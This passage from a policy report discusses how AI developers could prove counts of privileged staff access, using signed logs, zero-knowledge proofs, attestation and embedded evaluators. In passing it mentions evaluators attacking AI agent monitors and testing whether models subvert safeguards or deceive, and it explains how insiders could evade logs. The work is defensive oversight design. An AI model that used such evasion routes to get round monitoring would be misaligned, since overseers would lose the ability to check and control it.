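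*Consistency proof.* The next day the company adds two events with the fingerprints 507 and 326. They combine to 803, and the new root is 3 × 191 + 7 × 803 = 6,194, which gives 194. The company publishes 194 and supplies 803. Anyone who kept the first day's root can repeat this sum and confirm that the new tree still contains the old one unchanged. If the number of events in the old tree is not a power of two, the company must supply a few more fingerprints, but the check works the same way.

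### Why the log needs witnesses

A company can pass both tests while keeping two logs. Suppose the regulator's version contains the override and the public's version does not. Each log has its own root and grows consistently from day to day, and every inclusion proof works for whoever receives it. Someone has to compare the two roots to discover the deception.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda defines a transparency log as an append-only list of entries that is also "globally consistent". Witnesses provide this consistency. Each witness stores the last root it received, requires proof that the next root is consistent with it, and countersigns only one root per day. Readers ignore any root without enough signatures.

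If readers require signatures from four of five witnesses, the company needs at least three dishonest witnesses to get two versions of the log accepted, because any two groups of four share at least three members. If readers require only three signatures, one dishonest witness is enough.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, is an outside auditor of this kind for WhatsApp's log of users' encryption keys. Its *Monitor the Auditor* explains that the company checks the proof for each new version of the log, makes sure each period has only one version, and signs the result. Cloudflare also offers a tool that lets anyone repeat the checks. Suitable witnesses for an AI developer might include a university, a regulator and a rival company. They would see only fingerprints, so they would need no clearance and could learn no secrets.

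### Anthropic's record of staff access

The deployed system closest to a checkable record of privileged access covers customer data. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a service that gives customers an entry each time someone at Anthropic views one of their prompts or responses. Customers have to request the service, and Anthropic decides who is eligible.

Each entry gives the time of the view, the employee's department and a reason code, but not the employee's name. It also identifies the message, so the customer can look up what the employee saw. Views have two codes, one for safety or usage-policy investigations and one for incidents that affect the customer. Entries arrive within two business days. The customer also gets an entry when Anthropic keeps content beyond the usual retention period, for example as evidence for a child-safety report.

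In a beta version, Anthropic also commits each entry to an append-only, signed log, with a separate log for each customer. The customer can check inclusion and consistency proofs on its own computers. If it keeps earlier roots, it can detect any later change to its log. A reader who wants a total across all customers would still need witnesses, because one customer cannot see what Anthropic shows another.

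The service has changed quickly. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation mentioned no signed log and said that staff always viewed content before preserving it. Under the current version, an automated system can start preservation, so a customer who counted preservation entries over the whole period would be counting slightly different things.

The record leaves out a good deal:

- automated processing, such as safety classifiers reading the content
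- consumer plans, and the claude.ai seats that businesses buy
- the interfaces for files and for large batches of requests
- Claude on partners' platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud
- businesses that offer Claude to their own users
- some views of content that the customer sent before the service began

More importantly for a count of privileged access, the record does not extend to model weights or safeguards.

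Anthropic tells customers that an empty record means no human at the company has viewed their content. The signed log can't prove this, because its entries come from internal tools that Anthropic has set up to record each view. An employee who reached the data another way might leave no entry.

Customers who manage their own encryption keys have a partial check, because their cloud provider separately logs Anthropic's use of the key. But Anthropic's systems briefly hold keys in memory, so one use of the key may cover several views, and the two records won't match line by line.

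### Google Cloud's version

Google has a similar service with the same name. The table compares Anthropic's version with the one in Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*:

| | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the record | Eligible customers, on request | Every customer organisation, by default |
| What it shows about the employee | Department | Job family, employer and country |
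| Reasons for access | Two codes | Five codes, with details such as a support case number |
| AI systems | Leaves out automated processing | Includes access by AI support agents |
| Emergency access | No separate label | Can appear as "auto approved" |
| Proofs the customer can check | Inclusion and consistency, in beta | None in the guide |

The emergency label is the closest either company comes to counting break-glass access. Google lets customers require its staff to ask for their approval before accessing their data. In an emergency that meets strict criteria, staff can go ahead without waiting, and the customer sees that the system approved the access automatically. A customer could count these automatic approvals each quarter.

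In Google's log, all accesses under one justification have the same event number, so a customer can count either accesses or justifications. Some entries show only that an employee had permission to read customer data, not that the employee read it. Counting those entries would overstate how often staff saw the data, though that is a fairly safe error in a report on privileged access.

### Getting a total from secret records

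Neither service produces a public total, and the proofs described so far are not enough to create one. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that a log cannot prove it has returned every entry matching a search. A reader who asked for all overrides might get only five of the eight. To be sure of a category's total, a reader has to download and check every entry, which would expose any entries meant to stay secret.

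American courts have a similar problem with surveillance orders, many of which are under seal. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system that would let the public check those orders without reading them. It has three kinds of participant, all of whom post to a public append-only ledger:

1. A judge who approves surveillance posts a commitment to the order and the date on which the seal expires.
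2. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order.
3. The company that holds the data posts a commitment to its response, with a proof that it handed over only what the order covered.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Here it might show that the email address in the agency's request matches the one the judge approved, without revealing the address. An agency that forged an order could not produce a valid proof.

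For totals, Frankle and colleagues use secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their figures. Suppose three judges approved 7, 3 and 5 orders. Each splits her number into random shares that add up to it, and sends one share to each of three servers:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge A | 40 | −55 | 22 | 7 |
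| Judge B | −18 | 30 | −9 | 3 |
| Judge C | 11 | 9 | −15 | 5 |
| Server's total | 33 | −16 | −2 | **15** |

Each server reveals only its total, and the three totals add up to 15. If the shares are drawn from a suitable range, recovering any judge's number requires that judge's shares from all three servers. In the proposed system, the twelve federal circuit courts of appeals would run the servers.

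Frankle and colleagues tested this with randomly generated figures on a single computer that simulated the courts. Once the shares had arrived, adding up figures from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges exceeded some threshold could take tens of minutes. The zero-knowledge proofs were 287 bytes long. They took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create, and at most about a third of a second to check. All of this is fast enough for a quarterly report.

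Several AI developers could use the same method to publish an industry total, such as the number of break-glass incidents at all of them, without revealing any company's share. This would give readers the normal rate, which they now lack. A combined total would be a poor way to report thefts of weights, because it would hide which company had lost them.

Frankle and colleagues assume that courts follow the rules, so nothing in their design forces a judge's contribution to the total to match her commitments. She could post twelve orders on the ledger and enter nine in the calculation. The assumption may be reasonable for federal judges, but a developer that reports on its own staff can't ask readers to make it.

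*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) addresses an even harder case, where the rules are secret as well as the records. An agency would commit to both, then prove that the records comply with the rules. The design also prevents anyone from backdating a record. A developer could use it to prove that every override followed an internal policy too sensitive to publish. Readers would know that the company had not rewritten the policy afterwards to fit the overrides, but they would not know whether the policy was good, because any override would comply with a policy that let the chief executive do anything.

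### A proved count for an AI developer

A developer could adapt these methods to prove its own quarterly count:

1. *Fix the format.* Before the quarter begins, the company publishes its categories and the fields that each record must contain.
2. *Commit to each event.* When someone uses break-glass access or overrides a safeguard, the logging system writes a record and makes a commitment to it. It also gives a signed receipt to everyone involved.
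3. *Publish a root every day.* The company adds the day's commitments to a Merkle tree and publishes the root. Witnesses check that the tree has only grown, and countersign.
4. *Prove the total.* At the end of the quarter, the company publishes its count with a zero-knowledge proof that it is the sum of the committed records.

The second step would show outsiders the date of an emergency if, for example, the tree grew by 14 entries on 8 August and by none the day before. The company should therefore add blank records, which outsiders can't distinguish from real ones, to bring each day's total up to a fixed number. The imaginary developer in the model report had 39 break-glass sessions and overrides in July–September. At 50 entries a day for 92 days, its tree would contain 4,600 entries, of which 4,561 would be blank.

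The proof in the fourth step can use a kind of commitment that outsiders can add up without opening. Let *b* be 1 if a record is a break-glass session and 0 if it is anything else, and let *r* be a random number. The Pedersen commitment to *b* is

*C* = *g*^*b* × *h*^*r*,

where *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers and the calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. Multiplying commitments adds their exponents, so the product of all the commitments is itself a commitment to the total.

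A tiny example uses the prime 23, with *g* = 2 and *h* = 3:

| Record | *b* | *r* | Commitment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Break-glass session | 1 | 3 | 2 × 3³ = 54, remainder 8 |
| Blank | 0 | 5 | 3⁵ = 243, remainder 13 |
| Break-glass session | 1 | 2 | 2 × 3² = 18, remainder 18 |

The company publishes the three commitments, 8, 13 and 18. At the end of the quarter, it announces a total of 2 and reveals that the random numbers add up to 10. A reader multiplies the commitments to get 8 × 13 × 18 = 1,872, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. She then calculates 2² × 3¹⁰ = 236,196, which also leaves 9. The remainders match, so the total is correct, but she still doesn't know which records were the break-glass sessions. If the company had announced a total of 1, her second calculation would have left 16 instead of 9.

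With numbers this small, the company could search for a different sum of random numbers that makes the false total fit. That search is infeasible when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, provided that *g* and *h* come from a public procedure the company cannot rig. A large quantum computer could break this protection, so a company building the system now should consider proofs based on hash functions instead.

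The company must also prove that every *b* is either 0 or 1. Otherwise it could add a record with *b* = −10, which would cancel ten real sessions while all the arithmetic still worked. A short zero-knowledge proof for each commitment rules this out without revealing which value the commitment contains.

The proof can cover only records in the tree. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap says the company plans to have central records by 1 January 2027. Those would be a natural source for the tree, since a company with twenty separate logs could easily forget to connect one.

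### What the proof establishes

The proof establishes that the published count matches the log, so a developer could no longer publish 3 when its log contained 4, or give its regulator a different total from the public's. It also could not wait until the end of the quarter, see that the eighth incident would trigger an inquiry, and delete one. With a new root every day, anyone who wants to hide an event must decide almost at once, before knowing whether the event will matter.

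Signed receipts help employees expose a false count. If an engineer holds receipts for four overrides and the company cannot produce inclusion proofs for them, she has evidence that it left them out of the log, however large the published count is. Receipts help only when someone besides the person responsible knew about the event, because an insider who acted alone would throw the receipt away.

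The mathematics cannot prove that the log is complete, because an event that never entered the log has no commitment. In the March example, an administrator copied weights from a machine without a log, and the company could still prove its figure of 3. Frankle and colleagues accept the same limit and rely partly on incentives. If an agency leaves a request off the ledger, the company that received it can report this to the judge, but if the two collude, nothing on the ledger will reveal the omission. An AI developer usually has no second party that could report a missing entry.

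The proof can't show that a record is truthful either. As transparency.dev puts it, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." If someone logs an executive's override as "routine testing", its *b* is 0 and the proof is still valid. Someone with permission to read the records has to judge whether the reasons are honest. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives embedded outside evaluators a similar job for other figures the company publishes.

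Readers may mistake a proved count for a complete one. The company can reduce this risk by stating only what it can prove, such as "Our log contains 31 entries marked as break-glass sessions", rather than "Our staff used break-glass access 31 times".

### Attested hardware

Some chips can help show that a machine keeps a log at all. As the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software that loads and signs the result with a key built into the hardware, a process called attestation. An outsider can compare the signed hash with the hash of software that someone has already inspected.

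noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a scheme that Anthropic published with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025. A security chip measures every stage of a machine's start-up, and a separate server releases the encryption keys only if the measurements are as expected. Anthropic called it "just a sketch of our research".

A developer could extend this idea to privileged access. The key server would release the key to the weights only to a machine whose attested software had first added an entry to the log. Nobody could then decrypt that copy of the weights without leaving a record, which would close part of the gap left by the zero-knowledge proof. Someone could still make a second copy once the weights were decrypted, and whoever controls the key server could still bypass the logging requirement.

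Attestation also requires trust in the chip's maker. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a workshop that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, notes that current systems give limited protection against skilled physical attacks. Current systems are also generally impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. As noze points out, NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, lists sophisticated physical attacks as outside the scope of its protection. These limits are serious when the insider works for the company that owns the data centre.

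### Removing the access instead of counting it

Apple took a different approach with Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 to run AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. It built the servers without remote login or general debugging tools, so that its own engineers could not see a user's data, even during an outage. Apple publishes the software for outsiders to inspect and records the fingerprint of each release in an append-only log. An iPhone sends data only to a server that can attest to running software listed in that log.

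A count of break-glass access to users' data on these servers should be zero by design. Outsiders have more reason to trust this zero than the Norwegian hospital's, because researchers can search Apple's published software for other ways to reach the data. Meta has promised something similar for Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages. In statements quoted by sysdesign-wiki, Meta says users' devices will check the servers' software against a third-party ledger and researchers will get the software to examine.

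These designs still require trust. Apple makes the chips that do the attesting, so users have to believe that Apple hasn't built one that attests falsely. The designs also make servers harder to repair, since an engineer who can't log in to a failing server may have to restart or replace it.

Removing staff access suits the servers an AI developer uses to answer customers, because they run finished software that changes only with each release. It doesn't suit research, where people who train a model have to read and change its weights, and those who test its dangerous abilities need versions without safeguards. A company could reasonably remove staff access where it serves customers and publish counts of privileged access elsewhere.

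### Proving which model gave an answer

Provable inference addresses a narrower question than attestation does, namely whether a particular answer came from a particular model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer publishes a commitment to a model's weights, then attaches to each response a proof that the committed model produced it. A user could then detect that a reseller had substituted a cheaper model, or that an attacker had altered the text in transit.

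Anthropic's system, FlashProve, uses zkSNARKs, a type of short zero-knowledge proof. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the system's overhead as 70 to 95 times. That is too much computation for every response, but a company could prove a small sample. Overhead used to be a much greater obstacle. In March, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) called the overhead of existing systems prohibitive, citing proofs that took hundreds of seconds, and proposed a lighter method.

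Full proofs may not be necessary. Anthropic reported in October that it had built a prototype on its production systems to check that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all the text that passes between its models and its internal systems, which has caught one rare and harmless fault. It now prefers the term "inference verification", because there are several ways to get the same assurance.

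One method is to rerun a sample of prompts and compare the answers. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the main difficulty is that a model may not give exactly the same output twice, partly because chips can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order.

These methods would expose an insider who secretly replaced a released model with an altered one. If the proof also covered the system prompt, readers could tell whether a chatbot such as Grok was running on the one its maker had published. But an insider who runs a helpful-only model for his own purposes has no reason to produce a proof, and nobody outside the company expects one. Provable inference therefore can't replace a count of who used which model.

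### What exists now

The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | Status in December 2026 | What it could show about privileged access |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle-tree logs that outsiders check | Deployed for website certificates and WhatsApp keys | Nobody has changed or removed entries |
| Records of staff access to customer data | Deployed by Google Cloud and Anthropic, with Anthropic's signed log in beta | How often staff viewed one customer's data by the recorded routes |
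| Published software with attestation | Deployed by Apple for user requests | The software gives staff no built-in way to read the data |
| Attestation for the largest models | Not yet practical | Which software a machine loaded |
| Provable inference | Prototype | Which model produced an answer |
| Joint totals and proofs for court orders | Research prototype from 2018 | Separate organisations' secret figures add up to a published total |
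| A proved quarterly count of privileged access | Proposal only | The published count matches the log |

Even the court system's prototype seems to have been far from deployment. MIT News reported in 2018 that the designers were exploring a version for real use with particular federal judges.

A developer can start publishing a witnessed root every day before it builds the rest of the scheme. This part takes the least work, and it is the only part the developer can't add later, because the root has to exist before anyone has a reason to alter the log. A company that starts in January can decide in June whether to build the proofs, and then apply them to every quarter since January. An inspector who gets access years later could also check whether the log she is shown is the one the company had at the time.

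## Outside evaluators who see what the public cannot

A cryptographic proof can't show that the entries in a log are truthful, so someone has to read them, but publishing them would help attackers. The usual compromise is to let an outsider read the secret material and tell the public whether the published figures are accurate. For example, an auditor reads a listed company's books and gives investors an opinion on its accounts.

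Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and has them publish evidence and conclusions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs. Outsiders cannot learn this by testing the finished model.

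### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, who would report incidents and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge to attack it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

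A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes more of the terms. The team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, provided it doesn't reveal what they hide.

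These terms would suit a check on privileged access because, under any of the three examples, Anthropic could not remove a finding that it had undercounted its overrides.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge of employee-level access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The fullest accounts of the terms are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and in the passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. (Zvi Mowshowitz, who posts as thezvi, writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*.)

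| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
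| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; nothing published about internal-only models |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". It has to ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI is retreating from the pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The retreat may be temporary, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot.

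Two of the restrictions would badly hamper a check on staff access. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if OpenAI had published three overrides and an engineer told Apollo there had been four, Apollo couldn't publish her claim without a document or OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which insiders could misuse with the least chance of outsiders noticing. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

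None of these arrangements has produced an audit of staff access logs, and OpenAI's four assessments all concern models. METR's team at Anthropic could presumably ask for the logs, because its task covers the company's safety practices, but METR's list of publications up to early November contains no audit of staff access. The closest items are two exercises in which METR staff attacked the systems that monitor AI agents, first at Anthropic and then at OpenAI.

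### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It is the best test so far of what the public gains when an evaluator sees a great deal but can publish only part of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. Over eleven weeks from 12 August, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

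Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the one in its October terms. METR had begun the work two months before Anthropic announced those terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, and described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

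METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It used this right at the top of the report and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The right to disclose redactions matters because readers would otherwise misjudge the remaining evidence. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, and other choices of method give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader who thought this was METR's whole case might reasonably consider "twice as fast" an overstatement. Because METR disclosed the redactions, readers know that the conclusion also rests on evidence they haven't seen. They can't confirm the conclusion, but they have less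 reason to dismiss it just because the public evidence looks thin. Disclosure also makes redaction less attractive to Anthropic, because readers will know that it removed evidence.

The reader of the November report still has to trust METR's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the redactions to suggest that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to make. That may be right, but METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that outside scientists will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should as far as possible be able to form their own view of the evidence. The assessment could not meet that standard. The reader also has to trust that Anthropic gave METR the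 right records.

Checking a count of privileged access would require less trust of this kind. If a company published a count of 31 break-glass sessions and an evaluator found 34 in the log, the evaluator could report both numbers without revealing a secret or exercising much judgement. Deciding whether an override was justified is more like METR's task and would often involve equally sensitive evidence.

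### Corrections to published claims

METR has corrected Anthropic's public claims twice. When METR (2026) reviewed part of the February risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative when summarising a staff survey. It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to provide much evidence about risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence and called the evidence in the report inadequate. The counting error was small, but a reader of the published summary could not have detected it.

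The second case concerns wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

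The public statement was defensible, but only someone with the private version could see how narrowly. A developer with an inquiry threshold of eight break-glass incidents could do much the same by reporting "fewer than eight" when it had counted seven and was still arguing about an eighth.

### Designing a check on staff access

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is the most detailed guide to such arrangements. It sets out seven design questions. The right-hand column below gives answers for a count of privileged access, which the paper does not discuss.

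| Design question | A possible answer for privileged access |
|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Access logs, plus the approvals, key records and bills that could reveal missing entries |
| How do they gather information? | By searching those systems themselves and interviewing staff in private |
| How long does the assessment last? | It is continuous |
| When do they check? | Before each quarterly report, and immediately after a grave event |
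| On what terms do they work? | The company can't end the contract early because of a finding, and staff may talk to them without permission |
| What do they disclose? | Whether each count holds, what they asked to see, and what the company refused |
| Where do they take a serious problem? | To the board, or to a regulator if an executive is involved |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalation. Its options for escalation range from no formal procedure, through a senior safety employee or the board, to a government body. The choice is easier for a check on insiders than for most assessments, because an evaluator who suspects the chief executive shouldn't have to report to one of their subordinates.

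GovAI wants developers to start with three areas: the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. The second area would cover some privileged access, because agents often act with an employee's credentials, but it would not cover an engineer who accesses the model weights directly.

Filling in the refusals column of such a report would not be hard. Transluce already plans to publish what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

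The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had tighter terms. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Evaluators who must agree on their questions before seeing the logs can't follow up on unexpected entries.

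### Assurance levels

Two evaluators can both write "we found no problem" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence a finding deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, has them rely less on the company's statements, and looks at the company as a whole.
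- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still less for granted. Nobody can yet carry out audits at this level.
- **AAL-4**, also out of reach for now, would let auditors rule out any materially significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

AAL-2 should be enough to support the claim that a published count matches the log, because the auditor can read the log instead of relying on the company's summary. It isn't enough for the claim that no insider reached the weights without leaving a record. An auditor investigating an ordinary engineer can at least use records that the engineer's colleagues kept honestly, but a chief executive may control those records too. Ruling out hidden access by the chief executive means ruling out deception by the company, which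 requires AAL-4. An evaluator today should therefore assign a level to each claim instead of giving a single verdict on the whole report.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a finding that the log covers every machine holding the weights would lapse as soon as the company copied the weights to a new cluster.

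### How many entries to read

An evaluator with full access to a log may not have time to read it all. Suppose it has 10,000 entries and she checks 300 at random. If 1% of the entries are bad, the chance that all 300 are good is about

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

She will therefore find at least one bad entry with about 95% probability. But suppose only three entries in the whole log are bad. Each of the three has a 300 in 10,000, or 3%, chance of being in her sample. The chance that she misses all of them is

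0.97³ ≈ 91%,

so she has only about a 9% chance of finding any.

| Bad entries in 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 3 | 9% | About 6,300 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

An outside evaluator can sample access logs to find widespread laxity, such as engineers routinely using break-glass access for ordinary repairs. To find a single theft of the weights by sampling, she would have to read nearly the whole log, so for acts that grave she has to review every high-risk event instead.

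This needn't take much longer. Suppose 120 of the 10,000 entries involve copying weights, changing logs or an override by an executive. She reads all 120 and a random 300 of the other 9,880, for a total of 420. If the three bad entries are among the 120, she will read them all. If she has an 80% chance of recognising each as bad, she has about a 99% chance of recognising at least one (1 − 0.2³), but only a 51% chance of recognising all three.

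The plan fails if an insider can make his entry pass for routine, because a routine entry has about a 3% chance of being in the evaluator's sample. The high-risk group should depend on facts that the system records automatically, such as which file someone opened and from which account, rather than on the reason the user typed in, since FBI staff often mislabelled their own searches. Unlogged access is in neither group. To find it, the evaluator has to start from other records, as the Justice Department's inspectors did in 2007. Employee-like access makes that possible because she can read the bills and messages.

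Goyal and colleagues found a similar contrast in experiments on small AI models. Extra data and computing power helped auditors more than deeper access to the model when they were estimating how differently it treated two groups on average. But deeper access was decisive when they had to catch a developer who had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Access logs are a different kind of evidence, but the result supports giving evaluators the original records when someone may have tampered with what they are shown.

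### Who checks the evaluator

The evaluator who reads every high-risk entry is also an overseer, so the question of who oversees the overseer arises again. A company could influence her through her pay, her appointment or the threat of dismissal.

METR is in a fairly strong position financially. It says it relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In August it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies it assesses, which they could withdraw. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

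Anthropic's other large partner is Accenture, a consulting company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client, but it helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI's reputation. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

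Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. That is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but a company could use the same power to keep out a difficult investigator.

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

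The charge of closeness is hard to reconcile with METR's record, since it has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and disputed its wording on a sensitive question. The point about authority is stronger. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access and METR could only tell the public. A company can also put pressure on the people an evaluator relies on. OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, for disputed reasons.

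Without seeing any secret material, the public can check an evaluator's funding, its conflict-of-interest policy, the terms of its contract, and how often it has disagreed with the companies that gave it access. Its competence is harder to test. A regulator could plant some bad entries in a copy of the log and publish how many the evaluator caught. Alternatively, two evaluators could read the same 300 entries separately and report where they disagreed.

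Embedded evaluators are also insiders. METR's six people at Anthropic have access that outsiders lack, and a thief or a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to reach the weights or internal documents through them. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer's report should list evaluators separately under standing access and count their privileged sessions like anyone else's.

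Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and rules to stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency. Companies would lose at least some of their power to remove their evaluators, but the government could neglect the new body or appoint friends of the industry to run it.

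Mowshowitz suggests a more direct route, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full assessment. Legislators might not understand the evidence as well as METR does, and they could not publish all of it. But they could find out whether the redacted material supports the conclusion, and voters could remove them from office while Anthropic and METR could not.
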